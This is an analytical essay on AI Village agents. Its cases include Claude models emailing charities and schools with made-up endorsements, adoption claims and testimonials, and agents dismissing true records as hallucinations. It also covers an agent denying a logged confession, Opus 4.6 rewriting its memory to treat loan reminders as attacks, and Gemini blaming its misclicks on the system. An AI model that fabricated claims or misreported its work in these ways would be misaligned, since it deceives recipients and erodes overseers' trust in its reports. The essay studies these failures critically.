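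On 20 October the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents decided to build a benefits screener, a web page where people enter their circumstances and see which government programs might help them. The group's first version had broken links, and Claude Opus 4.1 built a separate one that worked. It covered more than 15 programs in six countries, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the timeline's page on this goal. Opus 4.1 put its version online on 27 October, behind a password.

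The agents planned to advertise the screener on Reddit, but Reddit blocked their computers. On 28 October they switched to email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted messages to organizations such as GiveDirectly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for others, including Oxfam. Links to the shared documents kept breaking, so the agents pasted their templates into the chat, where the others could read and reuse them. By the end of the day they had written to more than 50 organizations.

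Apart from automatic acknowledgements, only Heifer answered. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each got a reply from a different representative, and Tekofsky describes both replies as explicit rejections. Heifer could not accept the request, and its selection procedure was complex.

Other accounts of the replies differ. Kozobarich describes a single rejection, "polite, likely automated", and the timeline also lists only one. Both versions may be right, since a charity that gets many such requests could easily have a standard refusal that employees send under their own names. Comparing the wording of the two emails would help settle this. The answer makes little difference to the agents' claim, because neither a form letter nor a personal refusal is a review of the tool. But if the replies were automated, perhaps nobody at Heifer read the request.

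### From "declined" to "deploying globally"

Sonnet 4.5 made the first mistake when it read Heifer's rejection. It reasoned that Heifer had declined politely but had engaged with the agents, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool." The rejection doesn't show that, because Heifer could have turned down the request without opening the link in it.

Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had "declined" the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already use or approve of a product. On 29 October, the day they found the rejection, the agents sent charities follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines and cited Heifer in support.

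The table below follows the claim through Tekofsky's examples. It orders the emails roughly by the strength of the claim, which may not be the order in which the agents sent them.

| Agent | What it wrote | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning | Heifer "read and reviewed our tool" | A review |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, to the other agents | Heifer "declined" but "validated" the tool, which is "social proof" | A favorable verdict, and a use for it |
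| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an email | Heifer finds the tool "valuable" | Praise |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, to GiveDirectly | Heifer tested how fast the tool loads | A specific test, which o3 had really done |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in another email | Heifer's Senior Director tested the tool | A senior person as the tester |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer has adopted the tool and "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" | Adoption, and an opinion about a new use |
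| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer has fully adopted the tool, and one or two other organizations are joining | Adoption, and more partners |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | "Heifer International validated and deploying globally" | Worldwide use |

Unlike the rest, the line about loading speeds refers to a real test, which o3 had run and Sonnet 4.5 credited to Heifer. An agent could make this mistake by losing track of who did what. Such a mix-up doesn't explain the addiction programs. The published accounts mention nothing in Heifer's replies or the agents' own work that could have suggested them.

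Kozobarich quotes an unnamed agent making an even larger claim, that Heifer's teams were using the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%. According to the timeline, no users had accessed the agents' tools.

Most of the Heifer emails must date from 29 and 30 October, about eight hours of running time. The agents were working four hours a day, and they spent almost all of 31 October, the last day of the goal, trying to fix the indentation of one line in a file.

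Part of the claim also reached AI Digest's website. The timeline's page on the goal says that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener", which is Sonnet 4.5's original mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that page, in its separate job of summarizing the Village's history. It may have copied the statement from the chat or drawn the same wrong conclusion. Either way, the page is not independent evidence that Heifer looked at the tool.

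### Two notes in one memory file

Opus 4.1 is the most revealing case because it knew about the rejection firsthand. Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had received no reply from Heifer and had to rely on what others told them. Sonnet 4.5 had misread its own reply. Opus 4.1 read its reply correctly and recorded the rejection in its memory file, along with Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof. Tekofsky found nothing else on the subject in that file.

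Forgetting therefore can't explain what Opus 4.1 did. The rejection was still recorded in its file, unlike the "perhaps" in the library-hall example. Unless the file changed in between, Opus 4.1 could see its own note of the rejection when it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

Tekofsky calls this "doublethink", George Orwell's word for accepting two contradictory beliefs at once. She thinks doublethink is the most obvious explanation, and she found no sign in the Claude models' reasoning that they had decided to lie or exaggerate. But simpler explanations can account for much of this behavior.

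The two notes did not have to contradict each other. The replies came from different people at Heifer, and Opus 4.1 had seen only one of them. It could have supposed that one employee had refused the request while another had liked the tool. An organization can also praise something and still decline it. Opus 4.1's first emails combined the rejection with the social proof, which Tekofsky finds understandable because Opus 4.1 had no reason to think that Sonnet 4.5 was wrong. But this does not explain "deploying globally", since a charity that has declined a tool is not rolling it out around the world.

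The notes may also have served different purposes. According to Kozobarich, the agents recorded the supposed validation as an essential element of all future outreach. That note is closer to an instruction about what to put in an email than to a finding about Heifer, and an agent can follow an instruction without checking it against anything else it knows. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an essay about a confusing day in the Village, describes a similar case. Somebody hinted to Claude Opus 4.5 that a couplet by W. B. Yeats would be important soon, and the agent gave the quotation its own section in its memory file, marked "CRITICAL", with no evidence that the couplet mattered.

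An instruction to mention Heifer explains why Opus 4.1 kept repeating the claim, but not why the claim grew stronger over tens of emails. An agent's prompt includes its own recent actions, so Opus 4.1 may have used each email as a model for the next. If it made the pitch slightly stronger each time, it could have gone from "validated" to "deploying globally" without rereading its notes on what Heifer had written. A researcher should be able to test this with AI Digest's dataset by putting the emails in order and checking whether the claim grew in small steps.

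The task also encouraged this error, because an email that asks a charity to try a new tool is more persuasive if another charity already uses it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI companies optimize their models for things like helpfulness and completing tasks, which are not the same as truth. This describes training in general and doesn't show what happened in Opus 4.1's case.

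*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, argues instead that a model which hallucinates is making its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. It cites research in which features related to deception became active inside a model during a hallucination. If so, the model doesn't believe its false statement, and it has no second belief that conflicts with the true one. But this account works best when the model has no better answer, and Opus 4.1 had one in its memory file.

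Doublethink requires that Opus 4.1 believed Heifer had adopted the screener, and promotional emails are weak evidence of belief. The staff could have tested this better by asking the agent directly, outside any email, whether Heifer was using the screener, but they do not report doing so. If it had answered yes with the rejection still in its prompt, Tekofsky's reading would be much stronger. A no would have meant that it was writing advertising copy without consulting what it knew. That explanation is more likely on the published evidence, because it requires only habits that the agents also showed in their next project.

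### The puzzle-game emails

On 3 November the staff gave the agents two weeks to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents built a copy of Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. From 10 to 14 November they promoted it with about 120 to 150 emails, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another page that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The emails went to games journalists, podcast hosts, schools and hospitals' wellness programs.

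The agents' first emails were mostly accurate, but Tekofsky found that after about 5 to 10 emails they began to make things up. This time the errors didn't come from an agent misreading a reply and passing the mistake on. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start, telling the people behind a gaming channel called Wanderbots that it had followed them "for years", although it had joined the Village on 30 September.

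Haiku 4.5 claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it as a warm-up or a break for their classes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented player counts and testimonials from nonexistent teachers. The timeline's page puts the real number of visitors at about 25 by the end of the campaign.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning is rare evidence of how one of these inventions came about. The only reference to the figures in it was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which describes a common part of promotional emails. The agent had decided that its email needed this part and filled it in, apparently without asking whether it had any numbers.

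Haiku 4.5's claim may have had slightly more basis. It had sent about 60 emails to healthcare organizations, and none had bounced. It may have gone from "we wrote to them" to "they use it", which would be the same kind of leap Sonnet 4.5 made with Heifer, but larger and without a colleague's help. No published account describes the steps, so this is a guess.

### What spread and what each agent could invent alone

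The two campaigns together help separate what the agents took from one another from what they were likely to make up anyway.

The charity's name had to spread between agents, because Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could know that Heifer had replied only if another agent told them. They must also have got the idea that the reply counted in the tool's favor from another agent. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, so its mention of social proof also came from Sonnet 4.5. The best evidence of propagation is that all the Claude models invented things about the same charity in the poverty emails. In the game emails, where they had no shared claim to build on, Haiku 4.5 invented healthcare customers, while Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented teachers.

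Each agent could have started exaggerating on its own. Haiku 4.5 reported contact as adoption in both campaigns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up favorable opinions in both, first from Heifer and later from teachers. Tekofsky believes Sonnet made its claims about Heifer independently of Haiku 4.5, but she doesn't explain how she ruled out copying, and the agents were sharing templates in the chat. Haiku 4.5 had joined the Village only on 22 October, a week before Heifer's rejection came to light, so it can't have picked up the habit from months of its own notes.

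Without Sonnet 4.5's message, the other agents would probably still have sent charities false claims about the screener, but they would have named different supporters. The message led several agents to attach their inventions to the same real organization. This made the claim harder for agents in the Village to doubt, because an agent that wondered about Heifer would have found others writing much the same thing.

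The claim did not affect every model in the same way. GPT-5 sent only seven emails, and they contained the same kind of claims about Heifer and other made-up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote seven, and Tekofsky found them truthful. Seven emails may be too few to show that Gemini resisted the false claim, since the Claude models were only starting to drift at about that point. Gemini was also locked out of its email account for much of the poverty campaign, so it may have had little chance to write about Heifer. o3 wrote no outreach emails.

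The comparison between the campaigns has weaknesses too. The agents still shared a chat during the game campaign, and Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may both have written about teachers because one had read the other's emails. The game campaign also came after the Claude models had spent days writing exaggerated emails, and they could have carried phrases or habits forward in their memory files. A cleaner test would give each model a fresh memory, Heifer's rejection and the same task, and show Sonnet 4.5's message to only half of them. The staff have done something similar by repeating the games competition without letting the agents share information in the chat.

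### How many emails, and how the staff found out

Across both campaigns, the Claude models tried to send about 300 emails, and most contained false statements. They had also made up most of the addresses, so Tekofsky estimates that only a few dozen emails reached a person.

The timeline's figures are hard to reconcile with Tekofsky's. Its two pages add up to between 180 and 220 emails for all the agents, well short of the 300 Tekofsky counts for the Claude models alone. The pages also show far more emails arriving. The 60 healthcare messages, all listed as delivered, would by themselves account for most or all of Tekofsky's few dozen.

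The agents, however, treated an email as delivered if no error message came back. They had found that emails sent to "wellness@" followed by an organization's domain name almost never bounced. Some mail servers accept messages for addresses that don't exist and then discard them without telling the sender, so the 60 emails may have had far fewer than 60 readers. The staff's estimate is probably more accurate, though they haven't explained how they made it.

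They also haven't explained how they discovered the false claims. In a review of the year, Tekofsky mentions the discovery among several situations that called for new safeguards, but doesn't say whether somebody read the emails, noticed the chat or heard from a recipient. No published account mentions a complaint from Heifer.

Tekofsky's essay on the emails appeared on 21 November, three weeks after the poverty campaign ended. It originally said that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, and now says that they "attempted to send" them. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quotes the original wording. Binksmith, responding to Willison, wrote that the staff should probably have given their later instruction against unsolicited email when the agents first wrote to organizations about poverty. The agents first did so on 28 October, the day before they began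 to cite Heifer.

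## How did agents come to disbelieve true records?

The agents also mistook real events for hallucinations. On 27 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 told its colleagues that it had only imagined answering a reader of its blog, although its answer was on the page. In two later cases, from March and August 2026, agents came to doubt a message in their own group chat and a set of private messages that one of them had sent.

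### A comment on somebody else's blog

On 17 November the staff asked each agent to start a blog on Substack, a newsletter site, and find an audience. By the second week many agents were instead helping o3 fix an automated process left over from the poverty project. Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November and published a post about these repairs the next day.

That evening a reader asked in a comment whether Opus 4.5 was too "gullible" for long tasks in which other agents' messages could look like instructions. The reader mentioned the days spent on o3's repairs and the Yeats couplet that Opus 4.5 had saved because a stranger told it to, then suggested that Opus 4.5 write a post on the subject.

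Opus 4.5 answered the comment the next morning, calling it an "incisive critique". At 10:29 it mentioned the comment in a group chat update on its blog correspondence. At 10:41 Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it would now respond to the question, which it believed the reader had asked "on my Substack". It wrote "As I mentioned earlier", although it was Opus 4.5 that had mentioned the comment.

Sonnet 4.5 searched the comments on its own four posts and did not find the one Opus 4.5 had reported answering. At 10:54 it posted an alarm headed "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION DISCOVERED". The alarm included Opus 4.5's report with the label "YAML Post", from which Sonnet 4.5 could have worked out that the comment was on Opus 4.5's blog. Instead, it told the other agents that agents can sincerely believe in things that never happened, and that they must verify their sources.

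Opus 4.5 began to doubt itself within three minutes. At 10:57 it wrote that its answer "may be a hallucination on my part". At 10:58 it realized that the comment would have been on its own post, not on Sonnet 4.5's. This should have removed the doubt, since a search of one blog can't show which comments are on another. Opus 4.5 still went to check whether its answer existed.

Opus 4.5 was sensible to check the page, but it misread what it saw. The page had a comment icon with a 1 beside it. When Opus 4.5 clicked the icon, Substack opened an empty form for a new reply instead of showing the existing one. Opus 4.5 took the form's prompt, "Leave a reply...", to mean that it had never replied. It concluded in its reasoning, "This is a confirmed hallucination / false completion!" The 1 was presumably the number of replies and, if so, the page already showed that the reply existed.

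Opus 4.5 told the other agents and answered the reader again. When it opened the post's main page to see the new answer, it found two answers from itself. It later said they were 34 minutes apart. If it posted the first before its 10:29 update, it posted the second by about 11:03, so it probably had proof soon after 11:00 that it had not hallucinated.

### An essay about a hallucination that did not happen

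Opus 4.5 then wrote the post that the reader had suggested and called it "The Gullibility Problem". In it, Opus 4.5 repeated that it had hallucinated its answer, but added that it had since found an earlier answer, which it had "no memory of writing". If that earlier answer existed, Opus 4.5's original report was true and only its retraction was false. Opus 4.5 presented the discovery as a further complication and left the retraction in place.

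A reader named Ashika pointed out the mistake in a comment. At 12:01, 67 minutes after Sonnet 4.5's alarm, Opus 4.5 posted a correction in the chat that included the words "I Did NOT Hallucinate".

Opus 4.5 found it ironic that it had written a post about hallucinating because it wrongly thought it had hallucinated. The reader who had asked the original question thought the irony was that Opus 4.5 had written about gullibility after gullibly believing Sonnet 4.5. The timestamps support the reader's view. Opus 4.5 started to doubt its answer before it had looked at the page, and its only new reason for doubt was Sonnet 4.5's message.

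Opus 4.5 had some reason to distrust its memory. Earlier that morning it had forgotten answering several comments on its first post and had answered them again. But forgetting real answers gave it no reason to think that it remembered answers it had never written. Sonnet 4.5's count may have mattered more, because an agent that hears of three false completions in a morning will find a fourth easy to believe. No published account establishes whether the other three completions were in fact false.

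The Village's own history may not include the correction. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a machine-written profile, says the agent once wondered if an answer to a reader was imaginary. According to the profile, it was, and the agent then wrote a real one. This copy dates from November 2026, a year after the episode. The profile gives no date for the reply and could mean another incident, but the details fit this one closely. If it is the same incident, the profile repeats what Opus 4.5 believed at eleven o'clock and omits what it had learned by noon.

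### Five agents called Claude

Sonnet 4.5 probably looked on the wrong blog because it had confused itself with Opus 4.5. Five of the agents with blogs were versions of Claude, with names that differed by a word or a number. When one Claude's action appeared in the others' prompts, they could not reliably tell which Claude had done it. An agent knows its past only from its prompt, so it has to recognize its own actions by the name attached to them. The comment's subject may have added to the confusion, since it was about consciousness and the theory of knowledge, which Sonnet 4.5 called "exactly my domain".

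Claude Opus 4.1 made a similar mistake and wrote its own post in response to the comment, as if the reader had been addressing it. On Day 238, Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village, though it had been there for a month. It seems to have copied Opus 4.5's introduction. Neither mix-up led anyone to deny a real event, because neither agent searched for a record under the wrong name. Sonnet 4.5 did search under the wrong name, so its mix-up produced what looked like evidence of a hallucination.

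In the same week, the agents found that their views of shared pages and files did not match. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), the timeline's page on the blogging goal, describes what happened with o3's farewell post. o3 saw nine comments on it, Haiku 4.5 saw seven, and GPT-5.1 saw none, although the heading on its page gave the count as ten. Gemini 3 Pro counted eight different versions of one code repository among 11 agents. The agents concluded that they lived in "divergent realities".

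Ordinary causes could explain most of this. An agent's copy of a repository stays the same until the agent updates it. People may add comments between one agent's visit and the next, and a page may load only some of them. o3 had also spent days editing a file in a duplicate folder, so its changes never reached the real repository. Knowing this would have given an agent good reason to ask a colleague for a link before announcing that something didn't exist. Sonnet 4.5 raised the alarm without asking Opus 4.5 for one.

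### A confession in the chat

In March 2026 the staff gave the agents a reason to deceive each other. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) includes the instructions Tekofsky posted on 5 March. The agents had nine days to build a browser role-playing game. Each morning every agent privately rolled a die, and those that rolled a 1 were saboteurs for the day. Saboteurs had to slip egg references into the game and hide their role from the others. The agents could call meetings and vote out a suspect. Everyone had to reveal their roles fifteen minutes before the end of the day.

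According to Kozobarich, the only source for this incident, Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a routine progress update in the chat on one of those days that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 immediately called it out, but Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Internal memory ≠ chat messages" and insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

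That explanation was very unlikely. Tekofsky's instructions told the agents to record their role in memory, so Sonnet 4.5's memory file probably contained a note of the roll. But the other agents could have read that note only on the Village's website, and the rules forbade them to look for saboteurs there. Unless Opus 4.5 had cheated, it knew about the roll because Sonnet 4.5 had posted it.

Nobody seems to have made this argument. Some agents looked for the message and could not find it. Kozobarich doesn't explain where they looked, but the update may already have been too old to appear in their prompts. Others began to doubt the logs. Opus 4.5 apologized for "amplifying unverified information", although it had been the first to notice the confession. Kozobarich writes that by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

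Sonnet 4.5 may have been lying when it denied the confession. The rules would have allowed this, since a saboteur was supposed to hide its role. It may also have believed its denial. After a consolidation, its memory file could have contained a note of the roll but no note of having told anyone. Its reasoning from that hour might show which it was, but Kozobarich does not quote any. The published accounts also do not report what it told the others about this message at the end of the day.

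The date of the denied confession is also uncertain. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky's staff account of the 12-agent game, describes two turns that Sonnet 4.5 had as saboteur. On the first, it refused to sabotage anything, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done the day before. On the second, which the timeline places on Day 344 (11 March), it hid a phoenix among 15 new enemies, and nobody caught the reference until the agents revealed their roles. If the confession belongs to that day, the agents had the saboteur's own admission in their logs and still missed the phoenix. Neither Tekofsky nor the timeline mentions the confession, so they can't confirm its date.

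The agents had reason to believe Sonnet 4.5 had given itself away, since such slips happened in this game. Haiku 4.5, for example, announced its sabotage plan in the chat. But they also had reason to be careful with accusations. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so sure GPT-5 was a saboteur that it claimed to find a hidden egg message in the spacing of GPT-5's code. All the other agents voted with it, and GPT-5 left the game for the day, though Tekofsky writes that GPT-5 was never a saboteur.

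The agents had unanimously accepted a pattern that DeepSeek made up, but they came to doubt Opus 4.6's evidence, which was a dated message in Sonnet 4.5's own words. Having helped to expel an innocent colleague might well have made them hesitate the second time, even though this evidence was real. In both cases, the agent that got its way was one that would not back down.

### A loan and a real break-in

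By the summer of 2026 the agents had separate goals. Opus 4.6 was trying to earn as much as it could on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with a play currency called mana. Opus 4.5 was looking for Substack subscribers, and its Substack inbox became a channel between Opus 4.6 and Manifold's users. GLM-5.2, which had joined in July, was trying to maximize AI wellbeing, according to AI Digest's *GLM-5.2*.

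Opus 4.6 borrowed about 5,000 mana from a user called Bayesian and did not repay it by the 7 August deadline. The argument over the debt led Opus 4.5 to believe that somebody had impersonated it. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside author called floomf2653, reconstructs the dispute from the Village's replays. The author had been following the project for only several days and warns that the times are approximate, but links most of the main steps to a point in the recording.

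By late morning on 6 August, Opus 4.6 had discovered that it had hallucinated two Grand Slam titles it credited to the tennis player Jannik Sinner. It had money tied up in bets on him and considered selling them at a loss to meet the deadline. At about 1:55pm, Opus 4.5 wrote to three users about the bets and asked them to send money.

Immediately afterwards, somebody broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sent most of its mana away. This hack was real, though floomf2653 adds that it later turned out to be "white hat", meaning the intruder intended no harm. Opus 4.5 warned the three users not to send anything, although the intruder had not entered Opus 4.5's Substack account.

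At about 2:24pm, one of the three asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.5 passed the request on to the agents' chat and then to aydi, another of the three. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and asked the first user to email it directly. Opus 4.5 forwarded the refusal to two of the users but not to aydi. The conversation with aydi therefore still contained Opus 4.5's message with the request, and no sign that Opus 4.6 had refused.

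At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 read a message from aydi offering to cover the repayment and found the offer "VERY suspicious". It then scrolled back through the conversation, thought, "I don't remember sending those specific messages," and began to wonder whether someone had hacked it. The replay shows that Opus 4.5 had sent the messages itself.

The author calls this a hallucination, and AI Digest's profile likewise describes the alarm as probably "a hallucination from missing context". The profile may be repeating the outside correction, so it is weak independent support. Bad inference may be a better description than hallucination. Opus 4.5 was right that it had no memory of the messages, but agents often forget what they have done, so this was not a sign of a break-in. In November it had found a forgotten answer on its blog and accepted it as its own. This time there had been a real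 hack the previous afternoon, and the forgotten messages contradicted what the agents had since come to believe about the loan.

### GLM-5.2's pressure campaign

That belief came largely from GLM-5.2. After the hack, it began monitoring the public messages on Opus 4.6's Manifold page. The source dates this to 5 August in one sentence, but the replay link beside that sentence leads to the afternoon of 6 August.

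At 3:16pm GLM-5.2 warned Opus 4.6 that the user behind the 2:24 request was "STILL pressuring" it, now through a message on Manifold. GLM-5.2 recorded this as the 58th instance of "Pattern 14", the agents' label for attempts to manipulate them, and said the user was switching channels to repeat a refused demand. But Opus 4.6 had told this user to stop going through Opus 4.5 and write to it directly. The user had done much as Opus 4.6 asked, except that they sent a Manifold message instead of an email.

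At 3:24pm, after reading a message from a third person, GLM-5.2 claimed there was a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". One of the three parties was Bayesian, who was owed the money. In the messages that floomf2653 quotes, GLM-5.2 offered no evidence of coordination. Most of the people who wrote about the loan had a financial stake in whether Opus 4.6 repaid it, which could explain why they all asked for the same thing.

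At 3:57pm Opus 4.6 edited its memory file, changing the line "IGNORE ALL SPAM" to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". From then on, it treated reminders that the loan was due as further attacks, even when they came with help, such as when one user sent 5,000 mana and asked Opus 4.6 to use it for the repayment.

The supposed impersonation fitted this story well. GLM-5.2 accepted Opus 4.5's alarm as confirmation and didn't consider that Opus 4.5 might have forgotten its own messages. GLM-5.2 had earlier blamed a delayed email on a fault in the internet's address system and then publicly retracted the claim, so it could have been more careful. Opus 4.5 could also have checked the agents' chat from the previous afternoon, where it had passed on the same demand before sending it to aydi.

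Three of the agents then wrote a draft post about the affair, listing "the impersonation" as instance 66 of Pattern 14. They also wrote that the community had "spontaneously restored the balance" after the hack, with dozens of users giving 10 mana each. Those payments were the fee Manifold charges to send a message. The users were writing to tell Opus 4.6 to repay its loan, and the agents had treated their messages as attacks when they arrived.

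The author also argues that GLM-5.2's warnings helped turn Opus 4.6 against repaying. Before the hack, Opus 4.6 had been looking for ways to meet the deadline. After the change to its memory file, it turned down every proposal, and at 12:07pm on 7 August it refused to forward any money even if aydi supplied the full amount. This order of events fits the argument, but Opus 4.6 explained its refusal more simply, saying the payment would "directly contradict my goal" of accumulating mana. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* also concludes that this goal made the loan awkward to honor.

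Opus 4.6 had the same goal in July, when it was still willing to borrow, and on the morning of 6 August, when it was considering taking a loss to repay. The goal alone therefore doesn't explain why it changed its mind that afternoon. GLM-5.2's story may have made it easier for Opus 4.6 to do what its goal already favored. Replaying the afternoon without GLM-5.2's warnings would be one way to test this.

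### What a failed search can prove

In all three cases, agents looked at part of the record and drew a conclusion about the whole. Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on a blog where nobody had posted it. In the sabotage game, agents failed to find one message and began to doubt the logs that contained it. Opus 4.5 read its conversation with aydi, but the refusal that would have explained it was in two other conversations. An agent can't prove that a message doesn't exist without searching everywhere it could be.

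Confident colleagues made these gaps more persuasive. In November, Sonnet 4.5's alarm gave Opus 4.5 its first reason to doubt a true memory. In March, Sonnet 4.5's denial outweighed a witness's account and a log. In August, Opus 4.5 came to suspect those particular messages without prompting, but GLM-5.2 had already persuaded the agents that people were trying to manipulate them.

More checking would not necessarily have prevented the errors. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* calls the agent of that name the Village's "compulsive verifier", which is sometimes right and sometimes raises false alarms, then apologizes. An agent that checks often will also often fail to find things, so how it reports those failures matters. In its alarm of 27 November, Sonnet 4.5 first wrote that the comment did not appear to exist "on any of my posts", which was true, but in the next sentence it referred to "the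 non-existent comment".

Around the same time, according to AI Digest, GPT-5.1 was writing guides that advised the other agents to claim only what they could see from their own computers. Under that rule, Sonnet 4.5 would have reported only that its four posts had no such comment, and Opus 4.5 could have replied with a link to its own.

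## How did one agent's belief in broken computers spread?

Gemini 2.5 Pro reported what it saw on its own computer, as GPT-5.1's guides advised, but misread it. When its click missed a button and nothing happened, it concluded that the button was broken. From the summer of 2025 it blamed such failures on the Village's systems, and some other agents came to distrust their own machines.

### Two weeks of misclicks

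The belief goes back to that summer's merchandise competition. Gemini spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because, according to Tekofsky, it kept clicking in the wrong place. On 9 July it published an appeal titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". In the part reproduced in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Gemini blames "a fundamentally broken environment". Gemini was still writing about "catastrophic system failures" when it looked back on the contest in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*.

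Gemini recorded repeated interface errors in its memory file, which helped keep the belief going. Tekofsky thinks these notes led it to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. She doesn't know whether a fresh copy of the model would develop the same habit, because the Village has only had one Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The staff responded to the appeal by fixing Gemini's computer and talking with it until it felt better, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, a staff post from July 2026. The repair may have sent a mixed message, since it gave Gemini some reason to think the machine had been at fault. That summer the agents also gave one another "therapy nudges", including reminders to check where a bug came from, but Gemini kept reporting bugs.

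### Names for the faults

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, a February 2026 essay by Kozobarich and Horwitz, calls Gemini 2.5 the Village's self-appointed "Bug Czar". Kozobarich and Horwitz based the essay on many hours of watching the agents as outsiders. Gemini gave its problems names such as "Schrodinger's Repository" and "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell", and wrote of "adaptive security barriers", which it said caused a cascade of failures.

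One of the named faults, the "chat-to-calculator bug", began with Gemini's own mistake. Gemini hallucinated a chat icon on its toolbar, and when it clicked where it thought the icon was, the calculator opened. It also imagined receiving messages through the icon, while using the real chat to tell the others that it couldn't reach them. The computer had probably opened the program that Gemini clicked on. But the other agents couldn't see Gemini's screen, so they had no easy way to find out that the icon didn't exist.

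Gemini may sometimes have known that a problem it reported as a bug was its own mistake. In early 2026 its published reasoning often described a problem as a simple misclick, while its chat messages and memory file still described a bug. Kozobarich and Horwitz wonder whether Gemini was choosing to blame the platform, but they also suspect that a second model summarized the reasoning and changed its tone. If so, the mentions of misclicks may have come from the summarizer.

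### Twenty-six bugs

Gemini once led the other agents in a week-long debugging session, and together they documented 26 supposed bugs. In their essay, Kozobarich and Horwitz don't date the session, list the bugs or say who reported each one, so readers can't tell how many of the 26 an agent had run into itself and how many it had taken from a colleague. Gemini also reached readers outside the Village through the 17 posts it published during the blogging goal, two of which were titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

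According to the two observers, the Claude models gradually adopted Gemini's view. They read its confident reports of bugs like "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization", stopped trusting what they saw on their own screens, and gave up on tasks they could have done. The agents then treated one another's beliefs about bugs as shared evidence.

In a hypothetical case, an agent edits a web page and still sees the old text because its browser has not refreshed. It would probably reload the page if it had never heard of phantom edits, but if it had, it might report another one. Gemini could then cite the report as confirmation from a second computer, although the agent saw only old text and got the explanation from Gemini.

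The evidence for the spread is mostly the impressions of people who watched it. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their essay as "far from a rigorous or scientific document", and they quote no message in which a Claude abandons a task because of something Gemini had reported. Tekofsky, writing for the staff, also says that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers, though she gives no examples either. The doubt is therefore fairly well supported, but only Kozobarich and Horwitz make the stronger claim that agents stopped attempting tasks.

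Gemini's odd vocabulary should make the belief's spread easy to check. Another agent is unlikely to have invented "Phantom Edit Desynchronization" by itself, so a researcher could search the other agents' memory files for the phrase and see whether they attempted fewer tasks after it appeared there.

### Two months of silence that did not happen

At various times the agents also came to believe that the staff running the Village were gaslighting them, or were committing what the agents called the "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy". This made the staff's corrections less useful, because an agent with this belief could take a denial as further gaslighting or blame.

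The agents once convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. This was almost certainly false, since the staff announced a new goal in the chat every one to four weeks in 2025. Kozobarich and Horwitz, the only source for the episode, call it a collective hallucination but do not quote the messages or say which agent started it.

The last staff message could easily have dropped out of an agent's prompt without the agent noting it in its memory file. That could explain why one agent believed staff had gone silent, but not why several agents gave the same figure of two months. The shared figure suggests that they got it from one another.

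### The correction on Day 252

On Day 252 (9 December 2025), Binksmith told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini 2.5 accepted this and recorded it as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation". It wrote that the news had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework", and now called the failures it had named "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". These quotations come from Gemini's memory file, so they are much firmer evidence than the observers' general account of the group.

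Gemini blamed the system again despite the note. On the last day of a chess tournament later that month, it wrote to the helpdesk about "game-breaking bugs". Pillay (2026), writing in TIME, describes Gemini as "paranoid" during the tournament on Day 262, ten days after the correction. The staff told Gemini to do its best with workarounds, since the tournament was nearly over. Gemini called their response "deeply disappointing" and withdrew, then appointed itself the event's historian and compared itself to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The staff's reply may not have helped, because suggesting workarounds could have sounded like agreeing that the bugs were real.

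Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, reacted differently to being corrected. It had joined on 19 November, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*. When Binksmith remarked that Gemini models were "particularly prone to misinterpreting their mistakes this way", Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz do not say whether he made this remark on Day 252.

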